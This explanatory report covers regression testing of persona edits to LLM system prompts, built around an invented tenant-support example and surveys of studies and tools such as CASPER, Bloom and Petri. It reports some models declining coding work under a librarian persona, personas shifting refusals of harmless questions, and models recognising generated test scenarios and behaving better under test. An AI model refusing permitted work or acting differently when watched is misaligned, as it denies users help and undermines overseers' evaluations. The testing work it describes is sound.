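# Regression testing of persona and system prompt changes

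## What a persona edit is and what a regression test checks

Regression testing of a system prompt means rerunning a fixed set of checks whenever someone edits the prompt, to find out whether the edit made anything worse that it should have left alone. A system prompt is the block of instructions that a company normally puts before every conversation with an assistant built on a language model, which is a program that writes text in reply to text. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) describes the system prompt as the layer that fixes the assistant's identity, tools, output format and rules for refusing or escalating requests, and as a product team's main means of control.

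The persona is the part of the system prompt that sets identity, character, tone and manner. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the core prompts of its chat apps. According to the English prompt on its documentation page *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Claude "uses a warm tone", keeps its responses "focused, brief, and concise", and swears only when the user asks for it or swears a lot, and then sparingly. The same page also has rules on weapons, doses of children's medicine and helping people decide how to vote. Persona text is a small share of most prompts. Patsakis and colleagues built a simple classifier and ran it on 407 collected prompts. It put 2.9% of the words under identity and persona, 12.4% under formatting and style, and 58% under tools and protocols. These shares are rough, because the classifier matched the reference label on only 35 of 48 sampled blocks.

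A persona edit changes some of the persona lines in a system prompt and leaves the model and the rest of the prompt unchanged. The prompt in use is the baseline, and the edited prompt that may replace it is the candidate. The team makes the edit to change one behaviour, called the target behaviour, and also names guarded behaviours, which must not get worse. A side effect is any change in behaviour that the team did not intend, whether good or bad. A side effect that makes a guarded behaviour worse is a regression.

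### How much prompts change

System prompts tend to grow as developers add instructions to correct a model's behavior. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), the software developer and blogger Simon Willison suggested that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do before it was told to stop. For example, Anthropic reported on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models that it had found some regressions in how the model answered users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed them.

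Patsakis and colleagues compared 12 dated prompts that Anthropic published for its Claude Sonnet models. Each release added about 840 words and removed about 480 on average, for a total of 1,319 words changed and net growth of 362. Five of Anthropic's recent official prompts averaged 3,080 words. Some releases came with a new model, so a difference in behaviour could have come from either the prompt or the model. But the index of the archive, Anthropic's *System Prompts*, shows that seven of the eleven prompt changes kept the same model name.

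A single revision can also combine unrelated changes. Between July and November 2026, Anthropic published three versions of the Opus 5 prompt. The October version added a line against quoting users' messages back to them, a paragraph asking for plain writing, and rules on children's medicine and on conversations with people in crisis. Anyone who then noticed a change in the model's manner would need an ablation to trace it, which means removing one line or part of the prompt and measuring the effect.

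Long prompts often contain instructions that may conflict. Patsakis and colleagues found wording in favor of both brevity and thoroughness in 286 of their 407 prompts. In 85, they found instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them.

Patsakis and colleagues caution that only 31 of the 407 files came from an official source. The rest are leaked or reconstructed texts, and the researchers could not verify their accuracy, completeness or dates. In a second chain of Claude prompts, drawn only from leaks, the turnover was 15,049 words per step, more than ten times the official figure. The researchers read this as instability in the record of leaks, with no direct bearing on what Anthropic had in production. The flags for conflicting language come from simple pattern matching and do not prove a contradiction. The Opus 5 prompt, for example, calls for a high-level summary unless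 the user asks for an in-depth one, which mentions both without contradiction. The 286 prompts are therefore best read as places where a new instruction about length would sit beside older language about length. Patsakis and colleagues studied only texts, so they leave open whether such differences in wording change what a deployed model does, which a regression test checks for one edit at a time.

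### Why a failed test means less than in ordinary software

Regression testing comes from software engineering. A programmer who writes a function to compute the last day of a notice period also writes tests for it, such as one that checks that a 30-day period starting from 1 March gives 31 March. After every change to the program, the programmer reruns the whole suite of tests. The function always returns the same output for the same input, and only one output is right, so a test that passed before the change and fails after it nearly always means that the change broke something.

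Language models break these conditions. When a tenant reports a broken boiler, more than one reply can be right. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, point out that a check of the form "expected == actual" works poorly when many different texts are valid. They suggest supplementing or replacing it with scores from another language model or measures of similarity in meaning, and they redefine the aim of regression testing as consistent behaviour.

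*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024; not the Ma and Yang cited earlier) is an early paper on the wider problem, and it examines what happens when the prompt stays fixed but the model changes. The researchers ran four prompts for spotting toxic comments on five OpenAI models and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Over these updates, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. Even among the updates that raised overall accuracy, 87.9% turned at least one right answer into a wrong one. A test suite that required every right answer to stay right would therefore have blocked most of the updates that improved accuracy.

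A single failure under the candidate may be due to chance, and the baseline might also have failed on another run. A model usually draws each next word at random from a set of weighted options, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. Answers can vary between runs even at temperature zero. But chance does not explain every failure. Ma and colleagues ran inputs 20 times each and found that 63.8% of the changes from right to wrong occurred on inputs where the model had given the same answer every time.

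Small changes of wording matter too. Two of their four prompts gave the same instruction and differed in whether it came before or after the text to classify. With the model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, moving the instruction to the end lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 51.8% on general web comments but raised it from 63.8% to 79.3% on discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model dates from 2023, and current models may well be less sensitive to such changes. Still, the edit had opposite effects on the two kinds of input, so a test on only one kind would have wrongly predicted the effect on the other.

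The need to test a prompt edit is also easy to overlook. Zhou (2026) warns in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that updating a prompt template can change a product's behaviour without any visible change to its code.

Ma and colleagues proposed testing by slice, a group of related cases whose results the team reports together. A slice fails when its score moves past a threshold, so one flipped answer does not make an edit fail. An average over the whole suite would be too coarse, because regressions can be concentrated in one slice. In the GitHub data, 90% of the changes from right to wrong were in toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set.

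More recent figures come from *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026), which tested two prompt revisions that developers had made to mini-swe-agent, a program in which a language model repairs faults in other software. *CASPER* compared the old and new versions on 500 repair tasks, using the same small open model. One revision reworded the instructions for handing in finished work and renamed the command for doing so. The share of solved tasks fell from 56.4% to 50.6%. The other revision, which also changed the format in which the model issues commands, raised the share from 37.8% to 62.4%, but results got worse in 12 of the 60 slices, which were groups of about eight tasks. Chance may account for some of the 12, because a single extra failure was enough to count a slice as regressed. Neither revision was a persona edit, but the results show that changing only the prompt text can lower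 the share of solved tasks by several percentage points, and that performance can fall on some groups of tasks even when it improves greatly overall.

### The test as a procedure

A regression test of a prompt edit runs in this order:

1. The team freezes the baseline and the candidate, together with the model version and its settings, so that only the prompt text differs.
2. It assembles the cases. A case is one test input, or one scripted conversation, with a statement of what counts as passing. Cases that test the same behaviour form a slice.
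3. It runs every case under both prompts, several times each, and keeps all the answers.
4. It grades them. Ordinary code can count words or check a field in a form. For a quality such as warmth, the team needs a human rater or a judge, which is a language model that grades or compares answers. Either one works from a rubric, the written criteria for the grade.
5. It compares the two prompts slice by slice. It may add a side-by-side comparison, in which a rater sees both prompts' answers to the same input and picks the better.
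6. It releases, revises or drops the candidate, under a rule that it wrote down before it saw the results.

The rule can be put in symbols. Write B for the baseline and C for the candidate. Number the target behaviour 0 and the guarded behaviours 1 to K. Let qₖ(B) be the probability that an answer under the baseline passes a case on behaviour k, and qₖ(C) the same probability under the candidate. The edit passes if

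q₀(C) − q₀(B) ≥ δ

and, for every k from 1 to K,

qₖ(B) − qₖ(C) ≤ mₖ.

Here δ is the smallest improvement in the target behaviour that the team will accept. Each mₖ is a margin, the largest fall in guarded behaviour k that the team has agreed beforehand to accept. The team cannot observe the probabilities directly, so it estimates each one as the share of sampled answers that pass. The choice of margins therefore depends on how precise those estimates are.

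### The tenant-support example

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A letting agency has a language model answer tenants' messages, and tenants complain that the support agent is cold and long-winded. A team member adds a line to the persona: "Be warm and brief; keep replies under 80 words." The target behaviour is a reply that is both warm and under the limit. The team names six guarded behaviours.

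| Guarded behaviour | What a passing answer does |
|---|---|
| Stating legal deadlines | Gives the correct time limit to a tenant who wants to contest a deduction from a deposit |
| Sending emergencies to the emergency line | Directs a tenant who smells gas to the emergency number at once |
| Correcting a tenant's factual mistake | Tells a tenant who has misread the lease what the lease provides |
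| Asking for missing details | Asks which flat and which appliance, when the tenant has mentioned neither |
| Filling in the repair form correctly | Enters the right address, fault and urgency on the form that goes to the contractor |
| Not promising compensation | Offers no refund or rent reduction, which only the agency's staff can grant |

Companies make edits of this kind. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) found a new instruction to keep replies focused and concise. The same release added a rule that the model should make a reasonable attempt when a request leaves minor details open, instead of interviewing the user first, which is close to one of the agency's guarded behaviours. A few months later, Willison reported another brevity line among the additions for Fable 5.1 in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song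 lyrics* (2026). The model changed along with the prompt in both releases, so neither isolates the effect of the brevity line. The agency's edit does not change the model, so any lasting difference between the two sets of answers must come from the new sentence.

Suppose the share of warm, short replies rises from 30% to 80%. Five of the six guarded behaviours improve by two points each, but the sixth, sending emergencies to the emergency line, falls by five. The average over the six rises by almost a point. If the agency had set a margin of one point on emergencies, the edit still fails, because under the rule a gain on one guarded behaviour cannot offset a loss on another.

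## How a persona edit alters behaviour it does not mention

The sentence that the letting agency wants to add, "Be warm and brief; keep replies under 80 words," does not mention gas leaks or deposit deadlines, but it could still change how the support agent handles them. The model may infer how a warm, brief letting agent would behave and imitate that, for instance by soothing a tenant who has misread the lease instead of correcting the mistake. The new sentence may also conflict with another instruction, so that kind words fill the reply and leave no room for the deadline. Or it may change how the model interprets a line already in the prompt, so that "ask for any missing details" comes to mean one quick question, or none.

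Researchers have measured changes in behaviour that fit each of these routes, but the routes are mostly interpretation. An experiment can show that a model broke a rule more often once it had a persona. It seldom shows why, and one failure may fit more than one explanation. Evidence from inside models does not settle which route is responsible. Usama and Chang (2026) found in *The System Prompt Illusion* that persona prompts altered about half the layers of the open models they studied, which fits all three routes.

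### Inferring what the character would do

A model can act on an identity without any instruction about how to behave. Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, gave 12 programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI. Each task was to restructure, repair or write a piece of code, and 8 to 11 automatic tests checked the result. Only the system prompt varied. One version had no persona, and the others each described a person at some length: Maya, an engineer who builds careful structure; Ron, an engineer from small start-ups who keeps things minimal; and Linnea, a research librarian. Five runs of every combination produced 480 answers.

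Linnea was a control to test whether a longer prompt was enough to change the results. Her description was about as long as the engineers' but contained nothing about engineering, code, the length of answers or turning down work. With Opus, it still caused the largest fall in correctness in the study.

| System prompt | Opus 4.8: share of tests passed | Opus 4.8: change in length | GPT-5.5: share of tests passed | GPT-5.5: change in length |
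|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.92 | – | 0.97 | – |
| Maya | 0.87 | +16% | 0.96 | −3% |
| Ron | 0.90 | −30% | 0.96 | −25% |
| Linnea | 0.67 | −20% | 0.95 | −9% |

In 55 of its 60 answers as Linnea, Opus included a disclaimer, typically that it was a librarian and not a software developer. Twelve answers contained no code and scored zero. One of them read, in part, "I think you've got the wrong Linnea, or at least the wrong desk." The published averages imply that the other 48 answers passed about 84% of their tests, so the refusals account for most of the fall. All 59 of GPT-5.5's usable answers under the same persona contained code and had no disclaimer.

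The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance, but the count of disclaimers and refusals was exploratory, because they defined those measures after noticing the behaviour in the answers. All 12 refusals came from three tasks, each of which asked for new code. In the registered analysis, the personas' effect on correctness differed between the two models, but that difference was no longer statistically significant in a later check that allowed for similarities among answers to the same task. The study shows that this persona can make Opus 4.8 decline work it can do, but gives little idea of how often that would happen on other tasks or with other characters.

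Every request in the experiment also asked for the code as a complete code block, so the 12 refusals broke an explicit instruction too. Salomon and colleagues offer the interpretation that a persona works as a soft instruction that competes with the model's default tendency to help. Ron's result is ambiguous because his description said that his code is usually shorter than his teammates'. Both models wrote less as Ron, but they may simply have taken that remark as an order. Persona writers should expect a remark about character to work as an instruction.

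Personas can also change what a model refuses. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, assigned eight fictional characters to seven models through the system prompt and ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. At ten points in each conversation, they asked the model standard test questions. Some were harmful, and others sounded alarming but were harmless, such as how to kill a Python script. At the start of the conversations, models with a persona refused more of the harmless questions and answered more of the harmful ones than the same models without a persona. A test that counted only total refusals could miss both changes, because they partly cancel out.

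A persona can supply the reason a model gives for refusing a request. Late in one conversation, a user asked for Minnie Mouse's home address. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the film character Juno MacGuff, replied that it would not hand out people's home addresses. Without the persona, it explained that Minnie lives in a fictional world.

As the conversations went on, the models refused more of the harmful questions and came closer to their behaviour without a persona. Refusals of harmless questions rose further when the user interviewed the character, but not when the user asked for help with ordinary tasks, which is closer to what a tenant does. The personas also faded, and did so faster in the task conversations. The researchers think the growing conversation dilutes the persona text, though they did not test this. A language model graded the refusals, and it agreed substantially with one of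 the researchers on a sample of 250 gradings from the whole study.

### When manner competes with instructions

The largest measured drawback of a persona is that the model follows exact instructions less reliably. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected requests from real chat logs in which the user had given the model a role. They wrote two versions of each request, which differed only in a phrase such as "as a data scientist". Both versions had the same checkable constraints, such as writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a fixed phrase. The role was in the user's message rather than a system prompt, so the study only approximates a persona edit.

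All eight models met the constraints less often when they had a role. The fall ranged from 17 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 75% of requests to 58%) to 30 points in Llama 3.3 70B (from 89% to 59%). A program checked the constraints, so the result does not depend on a judge's opinion. The fall remained after the researchers accounted for the longer answers that models gave with a role. Most of it came from constraints on the body of the answer, such as required words, forbidden words and length. Compliance with constraints on titles and section labels fell less. Ji and colleagues propose that the expertise and explanatory style that a role encourages compete with the constraints. The pattern fits that explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

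The role also raised a judge's ratings of depth of expertise by about 8 to 20 points in six of the models. The rating rose by one point in Llama and fell by 0.2 in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but neither change was distinguishable from chance. Claude therefore became less obedient with no detectable gain in depth.

According to the paper's abstract, personas also increase "unsupported real-world specificity", meaning statistics, names and references that nothing in the conversation supports. The main results give this only weak support, with scores for avoiding such details changing by between −2.45 and +0.91 points. The abstract's stronger wording rests on further analyses. In direct comparisons, reported for six models, a judge preferred the answer with a persona on this point only 22% to 36% of the time. Four judges from different developers also rescored 200 pairs of answers from one model, and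 all four scored the answers with a persona lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.20 on a five-point scale. Finally, the researchers sorted 321 failures by type and found that unsupported statistics were the most common. But they sorted only answers written with a persona, so this analysis shows what the unsupported details looked like, not whether the persona made them more frequent.

The researchers checked for the effect of answer length in the Qwen models, and the fall disappeared once they controlled for it. They conclude that a role leads the model to elaborate, and that longer answers leave more room for unsupported details. If so, the agency's 80-word limit should lower this risk, while an edit asking for thorough replies would raise it.

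A persona edit can also reduce factual accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 personas, most of them experts, on six models. In their main example, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. However, a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of jailbreak attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. Longer persona descriptions tended to increase both the losses and the gains.

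Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona may push the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, but their figures allow another explanation. Under the matching expert persona, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Blind guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, and a score below that suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in the expected form, not that it had lost the knowledge. They also propose PRISM, which trains an add-on to switch on persona behaviour only where it helps, but this changes the model rather than the prompt. The study's main comparisons cover only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

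This kind of competition can occur without a persona. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) combined a formatting rule with mathematics problems and found that models followed the rule less often and solved fewer problems. An 80-word limit could cause similar losses even without the request for warmth. In the long conversations that Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied, models with a persona also followed instructions less well than models without one. In conversations about the character, the gap in answers to general instructions closed as the persona faded. One would expect this if keeping up the persona interfered with following instructions, although the accumulating conversation might have helped for some other reason.

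### When a new line changes how old lines work

Adding instructions tends to make a model follow its existing ones less reliably. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that several groups have replicated this finding. It cites an experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules about which words to include. The strongest models' performance held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) attributes part of the decline to conflicts between rules. It scored pairs of instructions by how often a model failed to follow both at once. A research review, *Prompt Governance?* (2026), adds that just reordering instructions can make a model's output less stable.

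These studies changed many instructions at once, or used artificial ones. *Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) tested a system prompt in real use, from Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks, 22 of which could be removed without breaking the assistant's tools or security rules. He wrote a test message for each of the 22, then removed those blocks one at a time. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and the English prompt, removing any one of them lowered average compliance across the tests.

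The largest fall he lists, 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed the removal of a rule against giving time estimates. If the 22 tests counted equally, losing that one rule could lower the average by at most 1/22, or about 0.045. Most of the fall must then have come from lower scores on rules that were still in the prompt.

Mason also tried rewording a Spanish translation of the prompt, in which many rules seemed to interfere with each other, since removing some of them improved overall compliance. He changed three of the blocks from commands into plain statements. For example, an order to use certain tools very frequently became an entry that listed their frequency of use as very high. The rewording also affected three rules that he had not changed. Before it, the model followed those rules better when other blocks were missing. Afterwards, it followed them worse when other blocks were missing.

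This is the most direct evidence that the wording of one line can affect compliance with another, but it is limited. The rewording experiment used one model and three runs per test, the model graded some of its own answers, and no native speaker checked the translation. Mason attributes the result to differences in the social force of commands across languages, but the experiment does not establish this. If the result holds up, whatever its cause, even a rewording that preserves a line's meaning needs a regression test.

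### Comparing versions of one persona

Most of this evidence compares a persona with no persona, whereas a product team usually changes a line of an existing one. The studies therefore show what kinds of side effect are possible, but not how large an effect to expect from a single new sentence. Public before-and-after cases from products are rare, although one concerns a length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt.

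*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study closer to the agency's situation. The researchers compared eight system prompts that differed in how warm they instructed the model to be, and ran each on 11 sets of test questions. Four of the prompts formed a scale, from one that called for direct answers without emotional language to one that put emotional connection ahead of almost everything else. A fifth called for warmth everywhere, and the other three called for it only under certain conditions.

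Each step up the scale lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on school mathematics problems, which fell from 91.5% to 84.6% overall. The prompt for warmth everywhere cut the score on trivia questions from 73.2% to 62.0%. A prompt that asked for warmth towards emotional messages and directness on factual ones avoided nearly all of the loss in mathematics and gave the best trivia score of the eight prompts. However, it produced less empathy than the researchers wanted, which they attributed to the model taking the instruction "do not add unnecessary warmth" too far.

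With Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt asking for warmth everywhere had the opposite effect on mathematics, raising the score from 39.0% to 64.6%. But it halved the score on medical reasoning, from 43.4% to 21.7%. Shi and colleagues think the long, detailed prompt may have helped Llama set out its reasoning, but they did not test this with an equally long prompt without the request for warmth. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may react less strongly. The rest of the study covers retrained models, in which habits can spread by other means.

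### What to guard, and why to test each model

A team cannot test every behaviour, but these results suggest which to test first. The most basic is whether the assistant still does its job, since a persona with no instructions about work was enough to make Opus decline it. For the agency, this includes checking that the agent still fills in the repair form instead of apologising and sending the tenant elsewhere. Exact requirements on the content of an answer come next, such as the date of a deadline, the emergency number or a phrase that the law requires. These resemble the constraints on which performance fell most in the experiment by Ji and colleagues. Factual answers and corrections need testing too, because the prompt that asked for warmth everywhere lowered accuracy on some kinds of question in both of the models that Shi and colleagues tested.

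The agency's list of six guarded behaviours does not cover refusals of harmless requests. The agency needs test cases for requests the assistant should answer, such as how to kill mould in the bathroom, and for requests it should refuse, such as how to get into a neighbour's flat, with separate results for each. If the agency later makes the persona more talkative, it should also check for invented details, such as a contractor's name or an arrival time that is not in its records.

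*Principled Personas* (2025) offers a formal standard for such checks: details of a persona that are irrelevant to a task should not affect how well the model does it. For a task T and a group of irrelevant personas, the measure is

Rob = min Adv(p, T), taken over every persona p in the group,

where Adv(p, T) is the gain in performance that persona p brings on the task. If the standard holds, the result is zero. Because the formula takes the worst case, a persona that happens to help cannot hide one that does harm. The agency could borrow the idea by writing its new sentence in four or five ways and looking at the worst result for each guarded behaviour. Warmth has no bearing on what the deadline for a deposit claim is, so no version of the sentence should make the agent more likely to get it wrong.

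None of these results can be assumed to hold for another model. The librarian persona that stopped Opus from coding hardly affected GPT-5.5. Matching expert personas lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 22 points and Qwen2.5 7B's by less than three. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the gap between having a persona and having none shrank with model size but was still there in the largest models they tested. The direction of an effect can also change. When Mason translated the Claude Code prompt into Mandarin, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from following one rule every time to never following it, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 went from never following it to following it every time. The agency has to test its new sentence on the model that answers its tenants, and test it again if it changes that model.

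## Building the set of test cases

The letting agency has a new sentence to test and six behaviours to guard, and it now needs cases for both.

### Where cases come from

The target cases come from the complaint that led to the edit. The agency collects messages that drew cold or long-winded replies and checks whether the candidate answers them better. But tenants complain only about problems they notice, and a tenant who got a pleasant reply that left out a deadline may never learn it was missing.

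Many of the guarded cases come from the existing prompt. For each line of the prompt, the team writes one message where the line should affect the reply and one where it should not. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for product teams, recommends this balance. If every case about emergencies described a real emergency, an agent that sent all tenants to the emergency line would pass. The prompt does not cover good habits that the model has without instruction, so the team also needs a list of what could go wrong. Zhou's list for regulated software includes omitted facts, advice outside the product's purpose, leaks of private data and unequal treatment of different groups.

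Past failures are a quick source of initial test cases. Anthropic's guide suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue. However, past failures don't cover what the baseline has always done well, and a new persona line can break that too.

Real conversations show what people usually ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. They measured how often the model misbehaved and compared the results with actual use after release. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparisons where the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had made earlier models misbehave predicted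 the direction correctly in 7 of 13, which is about chance. The study tested a new model rather than a prompt edit, but the result suggests that a suite built only from past failures is a poor guide to ordinary use.

A random sample will contain few rare events. If one message in 500 reports an emergency, a sample of 300 is more likely than not to contain none. The agency can add scenarios written by a language model to cover these events, but those scenarios have weaknesses too.

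### Single replies, conversations and tasks with tools

The simplest test case is one message and one reply, which is enough to test whether the agent states a deadline. Other behaviours take several turns to test. For example, if the agent should ask which flat has the broken boiler, the test case must also include the tenant's answer and check that the agent uses it.

The team can write the tenant's messages in advance, or have a second model play the tenant. Anthropic's guide says that testing a conversational agent often requires a simulated user. A simulated tenant reacts naturally, but the baseline and the candidate then have different conversations, and some of the difference in their scores may come from the tenant. Fixed messages avoid this, as long as they make sense whatever the agent says.

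A third option is to replay the start of a real conversation and test only the next reply, as Williams and colleagues did. Because the earlier replies come from the old prompt, the candidate may copy their style. The larger errors in their forecasts came mostly from differences between the test set-up and the real product, including tools that behaved differently than in the original conversation. Their worst forecast underestimated the rate of one misbehaviour by a factor of about twenty.

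A test case that involves tools needs a working copy of the system the agent acts on. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, which records what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the system afterwards. "I've reported your boiler" is a warm, brief reply, but it should fail if there is no repair form in the system.

### Three types of test from CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a method called CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), when many language models returned only a label, such as "positive" or "negative". CheckList's three types of test still work for checking a persona edit.

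A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known right answers, much like a unit test in software. For instance, if a tenant writes "I can smell gas in the kitchen", the reply must give the emergency number.

An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer. The agency could ask how long a tenant has to contest a deposit deduction, once politely and once with swearing. Both replies should state the same deadline. A warm persona might fail by soothing the angry tenant and leaving out the deadline.

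A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, if a tenant reporting broken heating adds that there is a newborn in the flat, the urgency on the repair form should go up and the reply should become more sympathetic.

Invariance and directional tests are useful where nobody has written down the right answer, because they check only how two answers relate. But two replies that give the same wrong deadline pass an invariance test, so the agency also needs cases with known answers. For an invariance test, the team has to specify which fact or decision must stay the same.

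### What code can check exactly

Code can count words, check form fields, look for the emergency number and read the log of tool calls. These checks are fast and cheap, and give the same result every time. Anthropic's guide combines several in an invented example about a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. It also checks that the ticket is closed and the refund processed. A judge grades only empathy, clarity and fidelity to the refund policy.

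Exact checks can fail good answers. Code that looks for "90 days" will reject "ninety days" or a correct calendar date. Checks on the agent's method can also be too strict. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result. It is safer to check the outcome and require specific steps only where they matter, such as verifying identity before paying a refund.

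The pass condition also has to cover everything that matters. OpenAI's *Evals API Use-case* (2025), a tutorial on detecting prompt regressions, uses ten sets of phone notifications and a judge that approves any summary that is "concise and snappy". The tutorial then breaks the prompt by asking for summaries longer than necessary, which is the only fault the criterion covers. A summary that left out a warning about an unauthorised login could still pass.

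According to Anthropic's guide, a test case is good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. The guide also recommends writing a reference answer that passes every check, to prove that the case can be solved. If a capable model fails a case many times and never passes, the problem is more likely to be in the case than in the model.

### Scenarios written by a model

Two open-source tools from Anthropic, Bloom and Petri, generate test scenarios automatically. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-stage process. A model studies a description of the behaviour to be measured, writes scenarios that might bring it out, and plays the user and any tools in each one. A judge then scores the conversations.

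To validate Bloom, the researchers wrote ten system prompts that each gave a Claude model a quirk, and compared each version with the same model without the prompt. Across 50 conversations per version, Bloom's scores clearly separated the two for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the transcripts showed was about as common without the prompt. The test resembles a persona edit because only the prompt differed. But the quirks were deliberate and Bloom had a description of each, so the result is weak evidence that it would detect a slight, accidental change.

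A poor choice of model to simulate the user could also hide a change in tone. For a quirk called "increasing pep", conversations run by GPT-5 showed a gap of about one point on a ten-point scale, while those run by other models showed about six. By default, Bloom produces new conversations on each run, so for a regression test the team should save one set of generated messages and use it for both prompts.

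Petri starts from seed instructions, short descriptions of situations that an "auditor" model acts out with the model under test. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

A model may recognise generated scenarios as tests and behave better than it would in use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and gave the seeds more concrete detail, such as names and places. Together these changes led to a median 47.3% drop in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. They also made the planted temptations subtler, and some models missed them, so those scenarios no longer tested what they were meant to.

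Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed a judge pairs of transcripts, one generated by Petri and one from real use, and asked which was the test. In coding scenarios, the judge mistook the generated transcript for the real one 4.6% of the time. The rate rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tools and code, but random guessing would have given 50%. The same approach did not help with chat scenarios. The agency should therefore give a generator its real prompt and repair form, and have staff rewrite the messages the way tenants write.

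### Keeping some target cases back

A team rarely gets a persona line right on the first attempt, so it reads the failures, changes the wording and runs the cases again. After a few rounds, the score on those cases overstates how well the prompt will do on others.

Part of the reason is luck. If the agency tries eight wordings on 60 cases, and every reply has an 80% chance of passing whichever wording it uses, the best of the eight will score about 87% on average. The other part is that the agency fits the prompt to the examples. *TextReg* (2026) describes how repeatedly revised prompts often grow longer and collect narrow instructions that suit particular examples.

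Most of the evidence comes from programs that revise prompts automatically, which go through the same cycle much faster than people do. In an experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), accuracy on the test examples was 95.3% when the program received them as feedback and 73.4% when it did not. *p1* (2026) found that a system prompt tuned on a single problem improved on that problem but failed to generalise. Tuning on slightly more problems worked much better.

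A small set can also fail to show which of two prompts is better. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared two sets of prompts that each got 16 of 24 development examples right. On 120 new examples, their scores differed by more than eight percentage points. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) chose a prompt using 24 tasks and then tested it on 500 others that shared no topics with them. The score still rose, from 0.702 to 0.781, but by less than on the original 24. The paper attributes the smaller gain to choosing the prompt on a small sample scored by a noisy judge.

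Both sets of 24 cases fall within the 20 to 50 that Anthropic's guide recommends. According to the guide, early changes to a product tend to have large effects, which a few cases can reveal, but mature products may need more. An Anthropic course page gives the same range for a suite that reruns whenever someone changes a coding agent's instruction files. A set of that size may catch a serious regression, but it is too small for choosing between similar wordings.

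The agency therefore sets aside some target cases that nobody consults while drafting. It splits the cases by topic, so that two versions of one parking complaint are either both used for drafting or both held back. If the team revises the sentence in response to held-back failures, those cases become drafting material and the team needs new ones. The same applies to a guarded case once someone has reworded the prompt to make it pass.

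### Slices and choosing cases under a budget

The agency groups its guarded cases by behaviour, because each behaviour has its own margin. With a larger suite, a team may not want to define every slice by hand or run every case after every edit. CASPER, the method from Muse and colleagues, forms the slices automatically and predicts which ones an edit has made worse. It works in six steps:

1. Run every case under the old version and record ten features of each attempt, such as the share of steps spent on testing.
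2. Sort the cases into slices with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines possible groupings and keeps the best. A good slice contains similar attempts that nearly all succeeded or nearly all failed.
3. Train a model to predict success from the ten features.
4. Run one to four cases from each slice under the new version.
5. Use a second model, trained on other changes with known results, to label each slice as regressed, improved or unchanged. It considers how the number of failures changed and how much of the slice was in the sample.
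6. Rank the slices with the regressed ones first. Within each label, put first those whose predicted success changed most.

The team can then run or inspect the slices in that order. Muse and colleagues compared the ranking with a random order on the two prompt revisions to mini-swe-agent. Their measure is higher when the slices that truly regressed appear earlier in the list.

| Prompt revision | Random order | CASPER, one case per slice | CASPER, four cases per slice |
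|---|---|---|---|
| New hand-in instructions | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| New command format | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

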